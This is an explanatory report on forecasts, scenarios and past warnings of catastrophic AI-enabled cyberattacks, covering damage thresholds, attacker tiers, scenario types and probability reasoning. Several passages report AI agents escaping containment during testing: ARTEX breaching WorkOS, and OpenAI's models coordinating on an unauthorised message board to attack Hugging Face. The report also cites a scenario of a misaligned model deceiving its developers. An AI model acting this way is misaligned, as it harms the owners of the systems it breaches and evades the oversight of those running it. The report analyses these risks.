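# Forecasts and scenarios of catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattacks

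## What counts as a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack?

A cyberattack is an unauthorised use of computers or networks to steal, block, alter or destroy data, or to disrupt equipment that computers control. A catastrophic cyberattack causes at least about $100 billion in damage, causes mass deaths, or cuts off an essential service such as electricity across a whole country for a long time. It is AI-enabled if artificial intelligence does work that would otherwise need skilled people, whether or not a human directs it. Officials and security experts have warned of catastrophic cyberattacks since the early 1990s, long before those warnings involved AI, but none has happened.

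The question became urgent in 2026, when AI models became able to find and exploit software flaws at expert level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, would have "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on OpenAI's own scale. A wave of cyber incidents called "Black October" followed, many of them linked to AI tools. BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported that most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms Reuters surveyed saw steep rises in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100%.

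### Flaws, exploits and payloads

Many intrusions begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, but an attack that reaches millions of machines at once usually needs a vulnerability (a security flaw in software or hardware) and an exploit (code or a technique that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow). Finding the flaw and writing the exploit take different skills. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that the leading models of 2025 were strong at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them, and that exploit-writing improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

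Exploits vary in what they let an attacker do. Some only raise the privileges of an attacker who already has access to a machine. Others break out of a sandbox, an isolated area where a program runs, or let the attacker run commands on a remote computer. Attackers often chain several exploits together. Halstead and Righetti reserve the term "elite exploit" for one that needs no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

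A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Once a patch is released, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it still endangers every machine that hasn't been patched. Lake (2026) describes a recent case in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. In October 2026, researchers using AI models found two roughly ten-year-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs 70% of websites. On 21 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later, it listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

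A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human action. Its payload is the part that does the harm. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files so that the attackers can sell the key. Data-wiping malware destroys the files, so the victim can't recover them by paying. Criminals have reason to prefer ransomware because wiped data earns them nothing, so states and saboteurs are more often behind wiping attacks.

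All of that concerns data, but attackers can also target industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as the breakers in a substation, the valves on a pipeline, or the pumps and chemical dosing in a waterworks. Many dangerous plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when it becomes hazardous. To wreck machinery or hurt people, an attacker generally has to understand the particular plant and get past its protections, whereas a worm's author needs one exploit that works nearly everywhere. Halstead and Righetti chose to model worms partly because attacks on critical infrastructure depend on a much broader set of skills.

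### Who attacks

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers by the largest operation they could mount, using a scale from the research institute RAND. The head counts come from a small survey and are rough.

| Attacker | Largest operation within reach | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
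| Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

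The number of attackers falls quickly as capability rises, and the handful of states at the bottom of the table have the most to fear from retaliation. Much of the worry about AI is that it could let the less capable attackers in the upper rows carry out attacks that now require the capabilities in the lower rows.

The incidents of 2026 involved many kinds of attacker. A single hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes the misuse of ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the intrusion. Within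 three months of its release in July, an attacker who was probably after money had used it to breach a South Korean finance company, and a group with links to China had used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator guiding the key decisions.

ARTEX also breached a company without being told to. While a security researcher was running benchmark tests with it, the agent escaped its isolated environment and took customer data from WorkOS, which serves software developers. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) describes an earlier case, in July, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. People disagree about who the attacker is in such cases. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, would hold the AI's owners criminally responsible.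 The dispute matters little for counting, since an attack by an unsupervised agent is AI-enabled whoever is considered the attacker. The Black October label, however, covers more than attacks, because human error caused some of the incidents.

### How large is "catastrophic"?

The lowest threshold in common use comes from *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on developers of the most advanced AI models. It sets "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about worms that cause $10 billion or more in damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asks separately about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and about a catastrophe in which more than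 10% of the people alive die within five years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

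Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya at about $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled nearly $21 billion. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that attackers would have to cut power to some 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is roughly ten thousand times the disruption of the worst grid cyberattack so far.

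| Threshold | Where it appears | Sense of scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | California Legislature | One bad rail crash; WannaCry |
| $10 billion | Halstead and Righetti | NotPetya; half a year of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI |
| 50 deaths, or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute | One bad rail crash; a week without power for 100 million people |
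| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI | The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | MIT | Somewhat fewer deaths than Covid-19 caused in the United States |
| 10% of the people alive, within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | About 830 million people; the Second World War killed about 3% |

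The monetary thresholds differ by a factor of a few hundred at most, but the death thresholds differ far more. A million deaths is 20,000 times the figure in the Californian statute, and a tenth of humanity is more than 16 million times that figure. The Forecasting Research Institute and MIT surveys both use $100 billion, but the first pairs it with 50 deaths and the second with a million, which in effect equates a death with $2 billion in the first and $100,000 in the second. Because the two thresholds are joined by "or", an event has to reach only one of them. A ransomware attack on a hospital network that killed 51 patients would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while doing a tiny fraction of $100 billion in damage, so a forecaster could consistently give that question a high probability and a $100 billion cyberattack a low one. Even a tenfold difference in damage can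 change the nature of the task, since van der Merwe judges $10 billion attacks on the grid to be qualitatively easier than $100 billion ones.

The thresholds also differ in what has to cause the harm. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only where a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so that clause would not cover a worm that a criminal built with AI and released himself, whatever the damage. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but excludes a worm that works as its author intended. The MIT survey puts cyberattacks in the same category as the development of weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do, so a model can reach "Critical" without anyone being harmed.

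### Scenarios, forecasts, stress tests and loss models

A scenario is a sequence of events that could happen, with no probability attached. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and the resulting scenario includes closed hospitals and blacked-out cities. Evidence that one step wouldn't work as described would refute such a scenario, for example if engineers showed that a utility's controllers would reject the crucial command or that crews could restore supply by hand within hours. Years without an attack would not refute it, because it includes no date or probability. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance of happening.

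A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, so it can be scored. In September 2023, Metaculus opened the question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. No such attack had happened by the deadline at the start of 2025, and the site resolved the question as No. The crowd's probability had fallen to 0.4%, which earns a good score, but that is easy to do in a question's last days. The outcome wouldn't have refuted someone who said 20% either, since events with a 20% chance fail to happen four times in five. Only a long run of forecasts can show that events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

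Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Halstead and Righetti asked for probabilities assuming that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Nobody can score the answers unless someone runs that study.

A stress test starts from the assumption that an event happens. A supervisor might tell banks to suppose that the payment system is down for three days, and then ask whether they could still meet their obligations. An exercise puts people in their real roles and has them make the decisions. The designers pick an event because it is severe, so the resulting loss doesn't show how likely the event is, and anyone who quotes it as a prediction has misread it. The result is wrong if a real disruption of that kind happens and a bank that passed the test fails.

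A probabilistic loss model assigns a frequency and a cost to each of many possible events, then combines them into a range of losses with a probability for each. Halstead and Righetti's model is simple. It multiplies the number of attackers who could release a worm by their willingness to do so and the damage that would follow. Insurers use far larger models that simulate thousands of possible years. Claims data can show that a model has the frequency of ordinary losses wrong, and better intelligence can do the same for an input such as the number of capable groups. Neither helps much with losses on the scale of $100 billion, where there are no claims to compare. Halstead and Righetti offer their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, which seems the right way to read any such model.

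### Annual probability, expected loss and the tail

Suppose a country faces cyberattacks of three sizes, each striking at most once a year. The numbers are invented.

| Damage from one attack | Annual probability | Return period | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | 5 years | $0.2 billion |
| $10 billion | 4% | 25 years | $0.4 billion |
| $100 billion | 1% | 100 years | $1.0 billion |

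The annual probability is the chance that at least one event of a given size happens in a year. The return period is one divided by that probability. It is an average, so a "hundred-year" attack has a 1% chance of happening next year and a 63% chance of happening at least once in any given century. The expected loss is the average loss per year, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. Here it is $1.6 billion, although the country loses nothing in about three years out of four and never loses exactly that amount in a single year.

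The tail consists of the rare, very large outcomes at the far end of the range, here the bottom row, and it accounts for more than half of the expected loss. An error in its probability therefore changes the estimate the most. If the true chance of the $100 billion attack were 3%, the expected loss would rise from $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion, whereas doubling the chance of the $1 billion attack would add only $0.2 billion. The base rate, or how often events of a given kind have happened, also gives the least guidance in the tail, because no cyberattack of that size is on record.

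Probabilities over different periods need to be converted to the same period before they can be compared. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years corresponds to about 2.1% a year, and a 1% annual chance corresponds to a 74% chance of no such attack in thirty years.

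## What do the published scenarios describe?

Scenarios written since AI entered the discussion have largely covered the same targets that attackers might hit, but few specify how long the failure would last or how many people it would harm. Many of the scenarios come from interviews. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the seven former officials and experts interviewed in February and includes predictions from readers in the security industry. Other scenarios come from a July 2025 meeting of fifty experts in Washington, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), and from exercises in which companies and governments rehearse their response. The scenarios fall into six overlapping types.

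| Type | Who attacks | What fails | Duration and harm | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or water | Mostly states | Supply to one or more cities | Usually unstated; one version is a slower recovery than in the 2003 blackout | Less time needed to learn how a plant works; attacks on backups |
| Banks or payments | Criminals or states | Payments and accounts at several institutions | Unstated | A shorter path from flaw to exploit |
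| Shared software, cloud or AI supplier | Criminals or states | The many firms that depend on the supplier | Data theft, fraud and disruption, with no figures | Malicious agents that contribute code; AI systems as targets |
| Hospitals | Ransomware groups | Hospital networks | Degraded care, with no estimate of deaths | Choosing and attacking many weak targets |
| Many smaller attacks | Almost anyone | Data and operations at many firms | Mass data wipes and corporate shutdowns | Speed and numbers |
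| Accidental escalation | A group that loses control of its agents, or a government that misjudges | Whatever the agents reach, or peace between states | Open-ended | Autonomy; misplaced trust in machines |

### Power and water

Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, described the most extreme attack. He worries that adversaries will use AI to break into sensitive systems, cut power and disable the backups, which would delay recovery. He compared the effect to several nuclear bombs but gave no figures or mechanism to justify the comparison.

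Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, described a smaller attack, in which the power goes out in a major city or several Midwestern ones, or water utilities stop working somewhere. He told Axios that a major attack would hit a few targets or one industry, because an attacker would be foolish to use up its best weapons on every target at once. This reasoning fits a state with a small stock of expensive exploits, each of which loses much of its value once defenders have seen it. The argument is weaker if AI makes good exploits cheap, and it doesn't apply to a worm, which needs only one exploit.

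Terry Cook, one of the newsletter's readers, was more specific about scale and expects something like the 2003 Northeast blackout, but with a much longer recovery, caused by a swarm attack on several systems at once. The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people, most of them for no more than two days. Van der Merwe estimated that a blackout would do $100 billion in damage if 100 million people lost power for a week. If damage grows in proportion to people and time, Cook's 50 million would have to lose power for two weeks to reach the same total. Whether his scenario is catastrophic therefore depends on the recovery time, which he left vague. On the same assumption, a week-long blackout in cities with 5 million people, which is closer to what Mandia described, would do about $5 billion in damage.

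AI helps the attacker here mainly by saving time. Control systems in power plants and waterworks have had flaws for decades, but intruders needed a long time to learn how each system worked. Experts told Axios that AI models are drastically cutting that effort, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on US water systems that apparently used an AI-generated script. Officials have also long feared models that can find and chain flaws in such systems unaided. The leading laboratories restrict access to their strongest cyber capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes rapid progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Faster intrusion doesn't by itself stop crews from restoring supply by hand, which the scenarios barely discuss.

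### Banks, payments and shared suppliers

Financial authorities have done more than most to rehearse an attack. On 18 May 2026, the G7's Cyber Expert Group simulated a large cyberattack across all seven countries, with finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities taking part. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's (2026) account of the exercise does not mention AI. In August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey asked financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for severe scenarios in which many firms, or a technology they share, fail at the same time.

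The G7 now plans tabletop exercises that deal with AI directly. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced them on 16 October, the day after the group's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Participants would talk through their responses to simulated attacks on financial institutions and payment services, without touching live systems, and the organisers would test how well the authorities detect threats, share information and coordinate. InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) adds that private banks may join, and that officials have not published the dates, length or scenarios. The official communiqué is more cautious than Katayama's announcement. In the passage that Radiocor's *G7* quotes, the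 ministers only "discussed" how frontier AI affects cyber risk and ways to strengthen their preparedness. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, finds the planned scenarios very similar to the catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years.

Recent attacks on banks have been much milder than anything in these exercises. In a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data on tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) presents the case as an example of the damage one person can do. However, stealing bank data does not stop a country from making payments. To stop payments nationally, an attacker would have to disable many institutions, or systems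 they all depend on, and keep them disabled.

A shared supplier is an attractive target because one successful intrusion there can reach thousands of firms. Jack Anderson, a consultant at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that malicious AI agents would become contributors to open-source software. Companies that used the software would then install more agents, which would steal data and disrupt the companies' work. Frédéric Rivain of Dashlane, which makes a password manager, expects attackers to compromise a trusted AI provider and impersonate it to commit fraud on a massive scale.

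In some scenarios, the attacker manipulates the victim's own AI into causing harm. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, expects attackers to do this without new zero-days, by feeding autonomous systems misleading data so that they do harm while working exactly as designed. Oliver Stephenson, in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of an AI that schedules maintenance at a power plant. He also points out that a vast number of applications increasingly rely on a handful of models, so a single exploit could affect all of those applications. This concentration can also help with recovery, since a supplier can send the same repair to every customer, but that works only if the customers' machines still start and their data still exists.

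### Hospitals and many smaller attacks

Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defence for cyber policy, worries most about hospitals. He sees only a small step from today's ransomware to asking an AI model to pick vulnerable hospitals, break into them and take them offline. Much of this scenario has already happened without depending on AI. In February 2026, the University of Mississippi's hospital system closed all its clinics after a ransomware attack. AI would increase the number of hospitals that one group could attack at the same time. When one hospital closes, ambulances can take patients to another, but an attack on every hospital in a region would remove that option. Sulmeyer did not estimate how many hospitals an attacker could take down at once, or for how long.

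Other former officials told Axios that a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one if it led to unprecedented data wipes or corporate shutdowns. Stephenson describes how AI might do this by setting up the infrastructure for known kinds of attack and carrying them out so quickly that attackers exploit flaws before organisations can apply the patches. This is the least speculative of the six types because no step needs a brilliant new exploit. In an early example reported by Axios, Amazon's researchers found in February that a Russian-speaking group had used AI to plan and run successful attacks on more than 600 network security devices.

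Whether such a wave counts as a catastrophe depends on whether the attacks are counted together or separately. A hundred unrelated attacks that each cost $1 billion would do $100 billion in damage, yet no single attack would come near that threshold. If one group carried them out as a campaign, or they all used the same flaw, most people would probably call them a single event. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an OpenAI researcher's essay on how the arrival of highly capable AI could go badly, similarly describes the most likely bad outcome from AI as a "hot mess" with many causes and no single decisive event. The researcher expects AI to help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers in the end, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and could give even a small hospital round-the-clock security staff. Attackers may adopt AI earlier, though, so the researcher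 does not rule out new kinds of attack in the short run.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion were less alarmed than most of the people quoted so far. They broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI incrementally, since phishing and stolen passwords were already profitable. But they met in July 2025, when models could complete hour-long software tasks only about half the time and still needed close supervision. The AI-run intrusions of 2026 have made that assessment of the technology out of date. The point about incentives has held up better, since criminals still have no reason to pay for a national blackout if they can make money from theft and extortion.

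### Accidental escalation

The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because an attacker would fear retaliation. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already gained access to critical infrastructure in the US, but Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said the US would respond to a direct attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. A government deterred by this threat could still cause an outage by mistake.

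The argument applies only to some attackers. A criminal group that doesn't expect to be caught has less to fear, and a state already at war may have little to lose by attacking. Another of the newsletter's readers expects China to accompany an invasion of Taiwan with AI-assisted attacks on Taiwanese and American defences. "At least as likely" is also Axios' summary of the interviews, and Axios didn't report how many interviewees agreed. In the remarks Axios printed, only Nakasone and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, described accidents or misjudgements. The others talked mostly about deliberate attacks.

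In remarks quoted in Axios' newsletter, Nakasone imagined a non-state group that uses a second-rate model and loses control of its agents, which then attack critical infrastructure. He thought the victim would probably be a poorly protected sector such as water or food. The accompanying article replaced the group with a state that had already breached the target systems. That attack would be easier, because the state's agents could start inside the network, while the group's would first have to break in.

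Inglis was more concerned about decision-makers. AI would both carry out attacks and detect them, and the information it passed on could make leaders so confident that they pushed the "Big Red Button". Stephenson lists nuclear command and control among the highest-impact targets for a similar reason. An intrusion into an early-warning system could lead a government to believe it was under attack. There have been false alarms before, including some that began when someone accidentally loaded a training scenario into live monitoring equipment.

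OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, in a real case of runaway agents. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* cites an independent assessment that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A year earlier, the Federation's participants could cite such behaviour only from controlled experiments. The case supports the runaway-agent part of Nakasone's scenario, but the agents did not cut off an essential service, so that part remains untested.

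The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The Hugging Face attack doesn't contradict that, because hundreds of agents can escape their developer's control for a few days, and even cause a blackout, without coming close to controlling humanity.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, states use cyberattacks as they compete over AI. China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of a leading American model. The US president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer in response, but they do little immediate damage because the developer has cut its data centres off from outside networks. The main danger in the scenario comes from the AI systems themselves. Each model helps to build and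 align its successor, until a badly misaligned one deceptively makes the next even more misaligned. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats this gradual path as more realistic than a sudden takeover, though less likely than it once seemed, and predicts some warning signs along the way. The theft and the retaliation could be plausible even if the takeover is not, but neither would meet this report's threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack.

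### Preparing for the day after

Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The catastrophe they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or with someone finding an unexpected use for an available model. Much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow.

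According to Curi, many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and many industry insiders expect one within six to 12 months, or by October 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders are worth listening to because they may have seen capabilities that outsiders haven't, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly a utility or a payment system recovers. It will also be hard to tell whether they were right, because they did not say what would count as a "major event".

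OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter published on 27 August, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. It lists hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet among the things at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations signed it, and a week later OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* put the number at more than 150. The letter asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, governments to fund and coordinate defence, and AI developers to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. As Axios pointed out, the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

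Some signatories sell the defences that the letter recommends, so they have a financial interest in the warning, though that doesn't make it wrong. A prediction of more frequent and more skilful attacks is much more likely to come true than a prediction of catastrophe, because breaches could double every year without any of them causing a national blackout.

### A blackout, step by step

The table below breaks down a hypothetical attempt by a hostile state to carry out Panetta's attack on a catastrophic scale, by cutting power to 100 million Americans for a week. Its steps are adapted from the "cyber kill chain", a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that security professionals often use to divide an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The table merges delivery with exploitation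 and splits the last stage in two. It also adds the decision to attack, because Stephenson notes that his own list of targets and capabilities leaves out what attackers want. The percentages are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds within a given decade if every earlier step has succeeded.

| What must happen | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A capable state decides to attack | 50% | 50% |
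| Reconnaissance: it learns the layout and equipment of enough utilities | 80% | 40% |
| Weaponisation: it builds exploits and a payload that work on that equipment | 70% | 28% |
| Delivery and exploitation: its code runs inside the utilities' networks | 80% | 22% |
| Installation: it reaches the control systems and stays hidden | 50% | 11% |
| Command and control: it keeps enough access until the chosen day | 70% | 7.8% |
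| Action: its commands black out the whole region | 50% | 3.9% |
| Persistence: backups fail and crews can't restore supply for a week | 20% | 0.8% |

Most of the steps have at least an even chance of succeeding, but the whole sequence has a chance of less than 1%. If AI raised each of the five steps from reconnaissance to command and control to 95%, the overall chance would rise about fivefold, to 3.9%. Even if AI made all five certain, the overall chance would reach only 5%, because the decision to attack, the spread of the blackout and the slow recovery would be as uncertain as before. For this scenario, evidence about how fast crews can restart a damaged grid could matter more than another test of how well a model hacks.

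Such a calculation can also make a disaster look far too unlikely. The table covers one attempt by one route, but an attacker who fails to enter a network can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three succeeds, and AI reduces the effort each extra attempt takes. There may also be many attackers and many ways to cause the same harm. If ten independent routes each had a 0.8% chance, the chance that at least one works would be about 8%. If all ten depended on the same slow recovery, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined chance would be lower, falling to 0.8% if they always did so.

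Correlation between steps has the opposite effect. If five steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the probability that all succeed is about 3%. But the 50% could be an average of two equally likely situations. In one, the attacker is excellent and the defences are poor, so each step has a 90% chance. In the other, each has a 10% chance. The probability that all five succeed would then be about 30%, nearly ten times as high. Success at the first step is evidence that the attacker is in the easier situation, so an analyst should raise the estimate for the second step from 50% to 82%.

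## What happened to earlier warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"?

No such attack has happened, but most of the people who predicted one gave no date, so their warnings can't be proved wrong. Winn Schwartau, a technology writer, coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, the year he testified to Congress about computer security. The phrase compares a surprise attack on a country's computers to the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941, which killed 2,402 people. American officials have used versions of the phrase ever since.

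### From RAND to Panetta

One of the first detailed scenarios came from RAND. In 1995, at the Pentagon's request, its researchers ran an exercise called "The Day After ... in Cyberspace" six times with senior officials and people from the telecoms and computer industries. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the scenario, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia around the year 2000 and attackers disrupt information systems in the US and allied countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age* reports that in the exercise, phone and power networks fail, banking systems malfunction, and planes and trains crash.

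Groups of eight to ten people played the president's advisers. They dealt with the crisis, then its aftermath, and then returned to the present to decide what might have prevented it. The order was meant to have them plan while the disaster was still fresh in their minds. The researchers' shorter summary, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), notes that participants took the threat more seriously the longer they debated it, although they did not want to overreact to what was "largely a hypothetical problem". One team dissented, arguing that the country could live with some weaknesses, that the distributed structure of networks offered protection, and that companies had growing reasons to secure their own systems.

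No such crisis occurred in 2000, but the designers had chosen that year as a setting, not a forecast. The US did eventually go to war with Iran. Lawson (2026) observes in *The Day After 2* that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

In June 1996, CIA director John Deutch testified that he did not know whether an electronic Pearl Harbor would come, and predicted only "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents" (Air Force Magazine, 1996). His testimony was more cautious than the newspaper report cited in Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*, according to which he had warned of "electronic Pearl Harbor" attacks. He gave no date for his prediction, but NotPetya alone later proved it right. In July 1996, deputy attorney general Jamie Gorelick went further than Deutch and told senators that the country "will have a cyber-equivalent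 of Pearl Harbor at some point".

The Pentagon tested part of the claim in June 1997 with an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, uses declassified documents to show how the team broke into military networks with off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet, and seriously disrupted command and control. The team's chief targeting officer said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. According to Security Magazine, the team took control of computers at US Pacific Command, but its attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight cities were simulated in a tabletop game.

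Intruders got into real Pentagon systems in February 1998. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in a briefing that the incident, known as Solar Sunrise, confirmed what Eligible Receiver had found, including the lack of an effective warning system. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers from northern California. By then there was good public evidence that military networks were easy to enter, but none that anyone could black out eight cities. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the organisers had made the NSA team prove that it knew how to take down the power system, but the Pentagon refused to publish the proof.

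In a speech on 7 December 1998, Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism adviser, said the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" was useful for getting people's attention, but stressed that the threat differed from Pearl Harbor in important ways (excerpts in Federation of American Scientists, 1998). He warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" again in his 2010 book *Cyber War*. The same year, former senior officials played the president's advisers in Cyber ShockWave, a simulated attack on phone networks and the power supply.

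The best-known warning came in an October 2012 speech by Leon Panetta, then defence secretary. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) quotes his description of an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralyse the nation. According to Richelson, in *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security*, Panetta also said a cyberattack could be as destructive as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He repeated the warning in 2019, and in 2026 he gave Axios a more extreme one, comparing such an attack to several nuclear bombs. Nothing close to the attacks he described has happened in the 14 years since his speech.

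### Dated and undated warnings

Panetta said what an attack *could* do, and Gorelick said "at some point", so no future could prove either of them wrong. Their statements are still useful as claims about vulnerability, just as a fire inspector can usefully call a building a fire hazard without saying when it will burn. The way to test such a claim is to try the attack under controlled conditions, as the NSA team did with the military's networks, because a year without a major attack is little evidence either way.

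Some of the warnings from late 2026 do have deadlines. Industry insiders in Curi's report expected a major event by October 2027. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, all of whom expected attacks on companies and critical infrastructure to be constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. The column also quotes Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, which was investing on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year.

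| Date | Who warned | What they described | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | RAND's exercise designers | Failing phones, power and transport during a crisis with Iran | None (set around 2000) | No such crisis |
| 1996 | Deutch | Very large and uncomfortable incidents | None | Happened |
| 1996 | Gorelick | A cyber equivalent of Pearl Harbor | None | Has not happened |
| 1997 | Eligible Receiver's designers | Intrusions into military networks; attacks on eight cities' power and emergency lines | None | Real intrusions in 1998; no such attack on cities |
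| 2010 | Clarke | An electronic Pearl Harbor | None | Has not happened |
| 2012 | Panetta | Destruction, deaths and a paralysed nation | None | Has not happened |
| October 2026 | AI industry insiders | A major event, most likely a cyberattack | October 2027 | Open |
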